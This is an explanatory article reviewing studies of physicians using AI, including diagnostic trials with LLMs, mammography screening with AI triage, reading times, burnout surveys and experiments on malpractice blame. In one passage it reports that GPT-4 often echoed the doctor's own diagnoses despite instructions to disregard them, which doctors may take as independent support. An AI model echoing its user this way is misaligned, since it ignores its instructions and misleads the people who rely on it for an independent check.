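The LLM made a much larger difference in another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025). The design was similar, and all 58 physicians who completed the trial had been trained to use LLMs. Those with access to the model scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. The abstract presents this as evidence of a critical need for AI education. But both groups had taken the training, so the trial measured the effect of having the model and can't show whether the training contributed. The doctors also started far lower than the Americans had, so they had more to gain.

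The physicians studied by Qazi and colleagues averaged 73.3% with wrong advice on half the cases, far above the 42.6% that this trial's physicians scored without AI. Partly wrong advice may have left doctors better off than no advice, but the comparison is only suggestive because the participants were different and the cases may have been too.

To remove the prompting problem, Everett and colleagues gave GPT-4 standing instructions, so a doctor only had to paste in the case. The doctor and the model each analysed it, then the model summarised where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. Of the 70 US physicians, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then read the analysis and could revise their answers.

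| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| LLM-trained physicians, Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The first and last of these trials used the same cases and scoring, and GPT-4 alone did about as well in both. The doctors scored much closer to it in the last trial, where the prompting was done for them. So the disappointing 2024 result probably came largely from how the doctors obtained and read the advice, and less from refusal to accept it. The later participants were also more used to the technology, with 39% using generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% using LLMs that often in the earlier trial.

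The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of doctors who later saw the model's analysis, because no separate group worked without AI throughout. These doctors knew they could revise their answers and may have tried less hard the first time. Some of their later improvement may also have come from looking at the case again.

Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. Showing it first did no visible harm here, though it can draw a radiologist's attention too early. But the researchers planted no errors, and relying on advice helps when most of it is right. The advice still sometimes misled doctors. In the group that answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor read the analysis and fell in 12, nearly always by one point out of four.

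Letting the doctor answer first created a different problem, because the model read her answer before producing its own. It often repeated her answer despite instructions to disregard it. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. The figure was 3% when the model had not seen the doctor's answer. Mammography software doesn't have this weakness if it scores the image without access to the radiologist's opinion. An LLM that has read a doctor's opinion may repeat it with added reasons, and she may take that as independent support. Nearly all the participants said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses.

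Vignettes also give the doctor the relevant facts at the start. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used simulated consultations, which are closer to practice, and randomized them to take place with or without AI help. The doctor's three leading diagnoses included the right one in 75% of 140 consultations with AI help and 65% of 120 without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was one extra correct answer for about every eight consultations.

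Some evidence also comes from real clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an LLM tool that reviewed their notes and warned them of possible errors. Independent physicians who rated the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI took part in the study. The benefit depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool, which fits the idea that good advice does not help unless someone persuades doctors to read it.

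### What a less accurate supervisor can add

The AI in most of these trials is now old, and newer systems do much better than doctors on written cases. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It works through a case in stages: it chooses what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

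MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The physicians worked alone, with no specialist team to consult, so the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another comparison this year that found a smaller gap. An OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, and physicians were in 55%.

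A doctor who is right less often than the AI can still improve its results, but only if she is good at telling its wrong answers from its right ones. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The doctor corrects some share *c* of its wrong answers and replaces some share *r* of its right answers with wrong ones. Her review raises accuracy if

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *r*

If the AI is right in 80% of cases, a doctor's changes raise accuracy only if *c*, the share of the AI's errors she corrects, is more than four times *r*, the share of its correct answers she wrongly overrules. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, *c* must be more than nine times *r*. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the doctor corrects 8 of its 20 errors but wrongly overrules 10 of its 80 correct answers. She is about three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, which shows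 real skill, but accuracy still falls from 80% to 78%.

One view is that a doctor who supervises diagnostic AI adds nothing or does harm. In the three trials in the table, doctors with AI never did better than the AI alone, and in two they did clearly worse. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, an August 2026 article in the trade publication Medical Economics, treats this as a problem for the next few years, but some doctors seem to have been making AI's results worse on written cases since 2024.

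The opposing view starts from the fact that someone has to question and examine the patient, and pick out the findings that matter, before anyone can write a vignette. Everett and colleagues point out that they took this work for granted in their trial, and that LLMs may have an advantage with vignettes because their training data often includes similar texts. A doctor who has examined the patient can notice that she left something out of her summary, or that the model misread the summary, as it did with the fever.

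A doctor may also think of diseases that the model did not list. Arya Rao and colleagues found that LLMs were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at differential diagnosis, the listing of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (reported in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 sometimes gave participants different diagnoses even though they had all pasted in the same case. A doctor who saw only one of those answers would have no sign that another run might have produced a different one.

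The argument for involving a doctor is stronger when she brings information the model lacks than when she reconsiders the same facts. It is unclear how long that advantage will last. MAI-DxO already chooses its own questions and tests, though in simulated cases, and Medical Economics cites reports that LLMs gather information better than physicians do.

Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to EconoTimes. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. The study could show whether MAI-DxO can get the information it needs from real patients, but it won't test how well physicians would supervise the system, because they will work separately from it.

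## How much checking AI leaves for doctors to do

AI can change how many scans a doctor reads, how long each reading takes and how much attention it demands. These don't necessarily change together. If software takes over the easier half of the scans, doctors read half as many, but their hours may fall by less than half and the remaining scans may be harder. Researchers have measured the number of readings well, the time they take less well, and the attention they demand hardly at all.

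### Fewer readings in the MASAI trial

The best count of the remaining work comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, two radiologists read each scan with the top risk score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the group, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists were told to switch on the software's marks only at the end of a reading.

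The main results of the trial were:

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
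| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Reading workload also fell in Denmark's national programme, by 33.5%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The trial's main purpose was to check that interval cancers did not become much more common when most scans had only one reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. It doesn't establish a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported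 mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports one. A difference of 11 cancers between groups of this size could easily be chance.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, but it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules rose from 45 to 68, though the low-grade ones, the least likely to become dangerous, did not increase. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

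The study also did not measure the radiologists' fatigue, strain, or how well they read scans without AI afterwards. Its design may even have protected their skills. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they worked without AI in about half their sessions. Radiologists at a clinic that uses the software for every scan would not get that practice. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

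### From readings to hours

The 44% is a count of readings. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) did not measure the time saved in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. Assuming that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, they estimated that the 36,886 readings avoided by then would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months.

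The Swedish method may have cut reading time by less than the 46% by which it cut the number of readings, because it removed second readings of lower-risk scans, which are probably quick. In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues measured median reading times of 16 seconds for scans tagged "normal" and 99 seconds for scans that set off a safety-net alert. If lower-risk and high-risk scans took those times under the Swedish method, it would cut reading time by about 34%, not counting consensus meetings.

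Reading screening mammograms is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres and timed 438,484 readings. The mean was 41 seconds and the median 25. Even counting each reading as a full minute, they estimated that screen reading took 6.5 of the country's 70.7 full-time breast radiologist posts, or 9% of the work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce that to 4.5%. Most of the rest of the job, such as examining women with symptoms, would stay the same.

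A few more recalls per 100 women screened could use up the time AI saves on reading. Hovda and colleagues allowed an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman. If AI raised the Norwegian recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take up 4.6 radiologist posts, more than the 3.3 saved on reading. By their figures, the saving disappears at a recall rate of about 4.9%.

At a minute per reading, the 48,444 readings avoided in MASAI would save about 800 hours, and the 83 extra recalls, at an hour each, would use up only about a tenth of that. The Norwegian calculation is still a warning about software that triggers many more recalls. It also shows why "44% less workload" shouldn't be taken to mean that a radiologist's working week is 44% shorter.

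### Whether each reading gets faster

In the German data, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that AI tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no tag. The tag may explain only part of this difference, because scans that AI considers normal are probably easier to read anyway. Eisemann and colleagues could not time readings without the software, so they could not measure directly whether AI speeds up reading.

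In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists for chest radiographs*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2023) compared reading times with and without AI in a Korean hospital. Eleven radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months, with the AI results visible for two months and hidden for the other two. Readings were on average 1.5 seconds shorter with AI, or two and a half minutes per 100 X-rays. The reduction came entirely from X-rays on which the AI found nothing, which took 10.8 seconds to read with the results visible and 13.1 with them hidden. When the AI found something, readings took about 18.5 seconds either way. Even the small overall reduction is uncertain, because fewer of the X-rays read with AI were abnormal, and the radiologists may have chosen the easy ones.

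Another study of chest X-rays, *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, found that readings took longer after health-screening centres introduced AI from the same company. Reading times rose for normal X-rays and fell for abnormal ones, the reverse of the pattern at the Korean hospital. Shin and colleagues suggest that differences in the patients and in what the software displayed could explain the contrast.

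Experiments with mammograms have also had mixed results. Schiaffino and colleagues cite one in which AI made almost no difference to reading time. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a reader study from Singapore, found that AI saved consultants about 10 seconds per mammogram and junior residents about 20. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) found a larger proportional saving in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, which used Swedish mammograms.

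| Study | Images | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Chest X-rays, hospital | 14.8 s | 13.3 s |
| *Concordance rate* (medians) | Chest X-rays, health screening | 14 s | 19 s |
| Experiment cited by Schiaffino and colleagues | Mammograms | 146 s | 149 s |
| Singapore reader study, junior residents | Mammograms | 70 s | 50 s |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Mammograms | 21 s | 13 s |

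The fastest readings also missed more cancers. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. When they read the same images again with AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found. They also recalled far fewer healthy women. Reading times alone can't show whether a radiologist saved time by skipping unnecessary checks or necessary ones.

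Large studies of routine records have not settled whether AI saves doctors time. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography Interpretation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185,044 reports from two Beijing hospitals that had introduced AI for finding lung nodules. It compared the change in drafting time for chest scans with the change for other scans, which the AI did not analyse. At one hospital, drafting time for chest scans fell by 1.4 minutes relative to the other scans, and by 2.7 minutes in the second year. At the other hospital it rose by 0.9 minutes, which could be due to chance, and researchers followed that hospital for only a year after the AI was introduced. The pooled result was an increase of 0.86 minutes, which describes neither hospital well. The study timed only the junior radiologist's drafting, not the senior colleague's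 review.

*Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in real clinical work. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported a saving, which was statistically significant in 13. But when the reviewers pooled the 12 studies similar enough to combine, in three separate analyses, they found no significant effect. Seventeen studies did not explain how they had measured time, and only one of the 45 non-randomized studies had a low risk of bias. More than half of the 48 had actual or potential conflicts of interest, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a critique of efficiency claims.

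So AI can make readings faster, but a hospital has little basis for assuming it will. There is much better evidence that AI can reduce the number of readings.

### Why rare misses are hard to catch

A doctor's attention matters most when the AI has missed something. If 80 of 10,000 women have cancer and the AI misses 10% of the cancers, it misses 8, or one per 1,250 examinations. Most of the MASAI radiologists read more than 5,000 scans a year, so at this rate each would see about four of these misses a year. Checking the thousands of other scans for cancers the AI missed would find none.

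With better software, the radiologist would find even fewer missed cancers. If the AI missed only 5% of cancers, it would miss one cancer per 2,500 examinations. Fewer women would then depend on the radiologist to catch an error, but she would get even less practice at catching them. She would also learn little from her failures, because a cancer that she and the software both overlook comes to light months or years later, if at all. Some of these cancers will be invisible on the mammogram, however carefully she looks.

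Psychologists have studied watching for rare events since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. Participants missed more jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge drew on this research for her warning about people who monitor machines. The research applies only loosely to radiologists, who set their own pace and have to make a decision about every scan.

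Research on low-prevalence search, in which people look for something that is rarely there, is closer to screening. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar pattern among breast radiologists, who missed 12% of cancers in a test set in which half the cases were cancers, and 30% when the researchers mixed the same cases into ordinary screening work. Neither study involved AI.

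The experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggests that people may miss rare cancers partly because they see something and dismiss it. The mammograms came from real screening, where the original radiologists had detected 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists read the same images without AI, in a set that was half cancers, and detected 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. They seem to have been readier to call a doubtful scan suspicious. The comparison is imperfect because these were different radiologists and they lacked the women's earlier images. But if this explanation is right, telling radiologists to look harder would not fully solve the problem.

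AI triage lowers the prevalence much further for most of the scans. Lång and colleagues give the number of cancers found at each level of risk:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 scans an hour, a radiologist reading only scans that scored 1 to 7 would find one cancer in about 100 hours.

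Lång and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists see the scores, expecting this to help them recall fewer healthy women from the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group. The trial's overall results are consistent with that. Any harm would fall on the few women whose cancers received a low score, and would be hard to see in the totals. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software if studies show it to be safe.

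The German study gives an idea of how much reading time and how many recalls it takes to find a cancer among low-risk scans. Its radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged "normal", or about one per 7,700. The mean reading time for such scans was 39 seconds, so reading each of them once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer. The radiologists also recalled 1,905 women from this group, or 95 for every cancer found.

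Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5%. So radiologists might find more cancers by spending that time elsewhere. But doctors found cancer in 20 women whose scans the software had called normal, and the case for dropping the check depends on the software staying as accurate as it was in the study.

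### False alarms

False alarms create the opposite problem, because doctors see them all the time. The best-known example is a model from the health-records company Epic that warned hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone had independently evaluated it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations. Sánchez reports that it flagged 33% of the hospitalizations with sepsis and 17% of those without, and that 12% of the hospitalizations it flagged involved sepsis.

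A positive predictive value of 12% means the model flagged about eight hospitalizations for each one that involved sepsis. The three figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospitalizations involved sepsis, and that the model would have flagged about 22 of these, along with 159 without sepsis. Staff who learned to ignore its alerts would usually have been right. The model also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, so staff who relied on it would have missed them too. These figures count each hospitalization once, so staff were interrupted more often than they suggest if the model alerted them repeatedly about the same patient.

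These results come from an old version of the model. Epic overhauled it in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, the news site STAT reported that year. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by another company, Prenosis.

More accurate software can still produce mostly false alerts when a disease is rare. Suppose an AI reads the mammograms of the same 10,000 women, detects 90% of the 80 cancers and clears 95% of the healthy women. It is far more accurate than the sepsis model, but it flags 72 women with cancer and 496 without. Its positive predictive value is therefore 13%, and the radiologist has to reject about seven of every eight alerts.

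In MASAI, the radiologists rejected most of even the strongest warnings. By the interim analysis, the software had placed the scans of 490 women in roughly the riskiest 1%. The radiologists had recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalls can rise steeply without a doctor to reject false alarms. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes a Californian study of 26,693 mammograms in which radiologists had recalled 7.2% of the women. The AI alone would have recalled 14% at its stricter setting and 41.8% at its more sensitive one.

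Rejecting each alert takes time. In the German study, scans that set off a safety-net alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, more than three times as long as scans with no tag.

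## Burnout and fear of blame among doctors who use AI

Radiologists who use AI often are slightly more likely to be burned out than those who seldom use it, according to the largest survey on the subject. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists at 1,143 Chinese hospitals between May and October 2023. After statistical weighting, 40.9% of the frequent users and 38.6% of the others met the definition of burnout. This kind of survey can't show whether AI caused the difference, but if it caused all of it, that would be one extra case of burnout for every 43 frequent users.

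### Two Chinese surveys

Burnout has three components: emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (a detached or cynical attitude), and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Liu and colleagues measured them with a Chinese version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory, in which people rate how often they feel the way each of 22 statements describes. Radiologists counted as burned out if they scored at least 27 of 54 points for exhaustion or at least 10 of 30 for depersonalization. A low sense of accomplishment alone did not count. The two groups differed mainly in exhaustion, where the frequent users averaged 22.0 points and the others 20.9. Their average depersonalization scores were the same.

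Before weighting, the gap in burnout was wider, at 42.9% of frequent AI users compared with 37.3% of the other group. Frequent users also worked longer hours (a median of 45 a week, compared with 40), read more images (131 a day, compared with 100) and were far more likely to work in large tertiary hospitals. When the researchers weighted the answers to make the two groups similar on these and other characteristics, the gap shrank by more than half.

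The main result is an odds ratio of 1.20 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.30). The odds of burnout are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and the ratio compares the odds in the two groups. The weighted percentages alone give a ratio of only about 1.10. The 1.20 figure comes from a model that adjusts for further differences. The association is weak on either figure.

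It was stronger among the radiologists who used AI most. Compared with those who used it seldom or never, the odds ratio was 1.17 for "regular" users and 1.39 for "consistent" ones. Liu and colleagues also divided the radiologists by workload and by how favourably they viewed AI:

| Group | Odds ratio, regular use | Odds ratio, consistent use |
|---|---|---|
| Light workload | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| Medium workload | 1.32 | 1.24 |
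| Heavy workload | 1.27 | 1.60 |
| Low acceptance of AI | 1.55 | 2.50 |
| High acceptance of AI | 1.10 | 1.30 |

According to the study's abstract, the association between AI use and burnout was particularly pronounced under a heavy workload, but the odds ratios don't rise steadily with workload. Radiologists with both a heavy workload and frequent AI use had the most burnout, but not significantly more than the two factors' separate associations with burnout would predict.

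The difference by acceptance of AI is clearer and did reach statistical significance. Having to use software they distrust may well tire doctors. Exhausted doctors may also think poorly of most things at work, including AI.

The main result is uncertain in the same way, because people answer a cross-sectional survey only once, so it can't show whether the AI use or the burnout came first. An exhausted radiologist may rely on AI more, and a short-staffed department may both buy AI and wear out its staff. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that burnout could drive AI use, but argue that the stronger association with more frequent use supports their findings. That pattern makes chance a less likely explanation, but it would also appear if exhaustion led people to use AI, since the most exhausted would use it most. Weighting can only balance what the researchers measured, and they had no data on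 how well each department was led, which is known to affect burnout.

For a later survey, *Burnout crisis in Chinese radiology*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2025) questioned radiologists and technicians at 68 Chinese public hospitals between February and July 2024. Unlike the earlier survey, it found that radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a review by the American radiologists Jay Parikh and Frank Lexa. Deng and colleagues concluded that hospitals could use AI to help prevent burnout. But their survey was also cross-sectional, so that conclusion is no more certain than the opposite one. Radiologists who found the software exhausting may have stopped using it or left, so that the remaining long-term users were the ones it suited.

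The two results could both be true, because Liu and colleagues asked how often radiologists used AI, while Deng and colleagues looked at how long they had been using it. A radiologist who started last month and uses AI on every scan is both a heavy user and a new one. Perhaps AI is tiring at first and people get used to it. Parikh and Lexa also suggest that length of use may explain part of the difference, and they caution that the Chinese version of the burnout questionnaire is less well validated than the American one.

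As of February 2026, these were the only two published studies to test directly whether AI use is associated with burnout in radiologists, according to a commentary by Nedim Beste and Thomas Dratsch reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Can AI save radiologists from burnout?* To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to measure burnout in the same people before and after their hospital introduces AI, preferably with randomized starting dates.

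Some studies have measured burnout before and after clinicians began using AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. In 2025 Kristine Olson and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians at six US health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe, and the share with burnout fell from 52% to 39%. The study had no comparison group, but small randomized trials published the same year also found some improvement. We can learn little about radiologists from these results, because scribes take over typing that few doctors enjoy, while diagnostic AI gives doctors something more to check.

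Burnout among US physicians overall has been falling while AI has spread. The rate was 48% in 2023, 43% in 2024 and about 42% in 2025 in American Medical Association surveys, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology among the most burned out specialties, new AMA survey says*. The latest survey covered nearly 19,000 physicians, and about 45% of the radiologists in it had symptoms of burnout, the fifth-highest rate of any specialty. Much of the overall decline is probably a recovery from the pandemic, and most physicians who use AI don't use it for diagnosis. Still, the figures show no sign that AI is making burnout much worse.

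### Whether radiologists feel that AI saves them work

Studies that count or time readings have mixed results on how much work AI saves, and radiologists themselves are not much more positive. In *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology*, a survey by the European Society of Radiology, almost 23% of respondents said that diagnostic algorithms had reduced their workload, and almost 70% said they had not.

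Radiologists' expectations about workload seem to have worsened since 2018. In the survey of the society's members reported in *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024), 47% expected AI to increase the total reporting workload, 32% expected it to reduce the workload and 21% expected no change. In the society's 2018 survey, 37% expected more work and 38% less. Reports of the 2018 survey often give the split as 49% to 51%, which leaves out the quarter of respondents who expected no effect. But only 2% of members answered in 2024 (572 of about 28,000), so the change may only reflect who chose to reply. Of those who answered, 39% were not fully trained radiologists.

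Just after citing the 2018 survey, Parikh and Lexa report that AI was associated with increased workload, with an odds ratio of 10.64. The figure comes from a separate study, *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* (Kwee and Kwee, 2021), and is based on predictions rather than measured workloads. Kwee and Kwee, both radiologists, took a random sample of 440 imaging studies published in 2019. Each read them and judged whether putting the findings into practice at his hospital would mean more work. The odds ratio compares their judgments of AI research with their judgments of research in the largest other field.

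At the university hospital, 286 of the studies seemed useful for patient care. Adopting the findings would have increased the workload for 33 of the 38 AI studies (87%) and 105 of the other 248 (42%). Extra work was therefore about twice as likely with the AI studies, and the odds ratio looks so large because odds climb steeply as a percentage nears 100. Almost all the extra work would have come from processing and interpreting the AI's results. This was a sensible worry in 2019, when many studies proposed new measurements for radiologists to make, but the findings are poor evidence about current screening software, which can make whole readings unnecessary.

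Even where AI reduces the number of readings, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists' days may not become less tiring. Parikh and Lexa point out that normal screening scans let radiologists work quickly and without interruption, and keep them familiar with healthy anatomy. A radiologist who reads only complicated cancer follow-ups and post-operative brain scans all day may be under more stress even while reading fewer scans. In many American practices, pay also depends on the number of examinations read, with little allowance for difficulty, so losing the easy ones could lower a radiologist's income. But software that handled routine work during the day could spare radiologists late shifts. Parikh and Lexa found no good long-term data on these effects, and they describe the evidence on burnout as conflicting and inconclusive.

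### Blame when the AI was right

Parikh and Lexa also connect burnout with the fear of being sued. In a survey of members of the Society of Breast Imaging, over 52% named this fear as a source of stress, making it the third most common. That figure covers malpractice in general, so it doesn't measure whether AI adds to the fear. But AI does create new ways to be at fault, because a doctor can harm a patient by following its wrong advice or by rejecting its correct advice. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so if a radiologist dismisses a mark and a tumour later appears in the same place, the patient's lawyer can point to the mark. Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with the AI, which slows them down and, in Parikh and Lexa's view, causes resentment.

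Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how jurors might react by asking more than 1,300 members of the public to judge lawsuits against an imaginary radiologist. The experiment was published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain in one case and an abnormality in the chest in the other. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found what the radiologist missed or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

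A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reused the brain-bleed case with 282 new participants. This time the AI always found the bleed, but the radiologist still missed it. Half of the participants read that he had looked at the scan once, with the AI result. The other half read that he had looked at it first without the AI result and then again with it.

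| Experiment | What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No mention of AI | 56% |
| 2025 | AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025 | AI also missed it; participants knew its error rate | about 33% |
| 2025 | AI found the bleed | 73% |
| Follow-up | AI found the bleed; one reading, with AI | 75% |
| Follow-up | AI found the bleed; one reading without AI, then one with it | 53% |

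The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in every version. When the AI had caught the bleed, the share of participants who blamed him was 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was involved. When the AI had also missed it, the share was only 6 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could be chance if each version had about 130 participants. On this evidence, disagreeing with the AI increases blame more than agreeing with it reduces blame. In the lung case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

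Participants who knew the AI's error rate were more forgiving. In the version where the AI also missed the bleed, they saw its false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Brown University quotes Bernstein as saying that people also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI once they know it makes mistakes. He thinks many people otherwise assume it gets everything right.

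An AI's error rate matters in court because juries see an unusual sample of its alerts. In the German screening study, only about 9% of the safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist who dismissed one was usually right. Patients don't sue over false alarms that doctors correctly ignored, so the alerts that reach court are the few that turned out to be true. Without the error rate, jurors can't know how often the other alerts were false.

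In the follow-up, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from 75% to 53% when the radiologist looked at the scan before seeing the AI's answer. That is about the same share as when a radiologist missed a bleed without using AI. The extra reading didn't help the patient in the story, so participants were apparently giving the radiologist credit for taking care. In a hospital, however, the extra reading would reduce any time the software saves.

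These percentages don't predict what a court would do. The participants read a short summary and were not deciding a real case. More than half sided with the patient even when no AI was involved, while real American juries find for the doctor in most malpractice trials, and most claims never reach trial. The differences between versions of the case are more informative, because participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the changes in the story probably caused those differences.

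### Following the advice or overruling it

Bernstein's radiologist always either ignored a correct warning or made the same mistake as the software. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) compares doctors who accept AI advice with doctors who reject it, though in a case about treatment. In the study, 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who consulted an AI system before treating a patient, and the patient was then harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either followed the recommendation or did the opposite.

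Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge, so the physicians represented the people whose opinion would count most there. In the scenario, a doctor chose between a standard and a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a patient with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

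The average ratings are easier to compare when grouped by the dose the patient received:

| Dose given | What the AI had advised | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints one of the physicians' ratings as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

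All three groups rated the doctor higher when the AI had agreed with her, whichever dose she chose. Among the Americans, the difference was 0.42 points for either dose. German physicians rated her 0.76 points higher for the non-standard dose and 0.24 points higher for the standard one, though the 0.24 could be chance. German adults rated her 0.07 points higher for the non-standard dose, which could also be chance.

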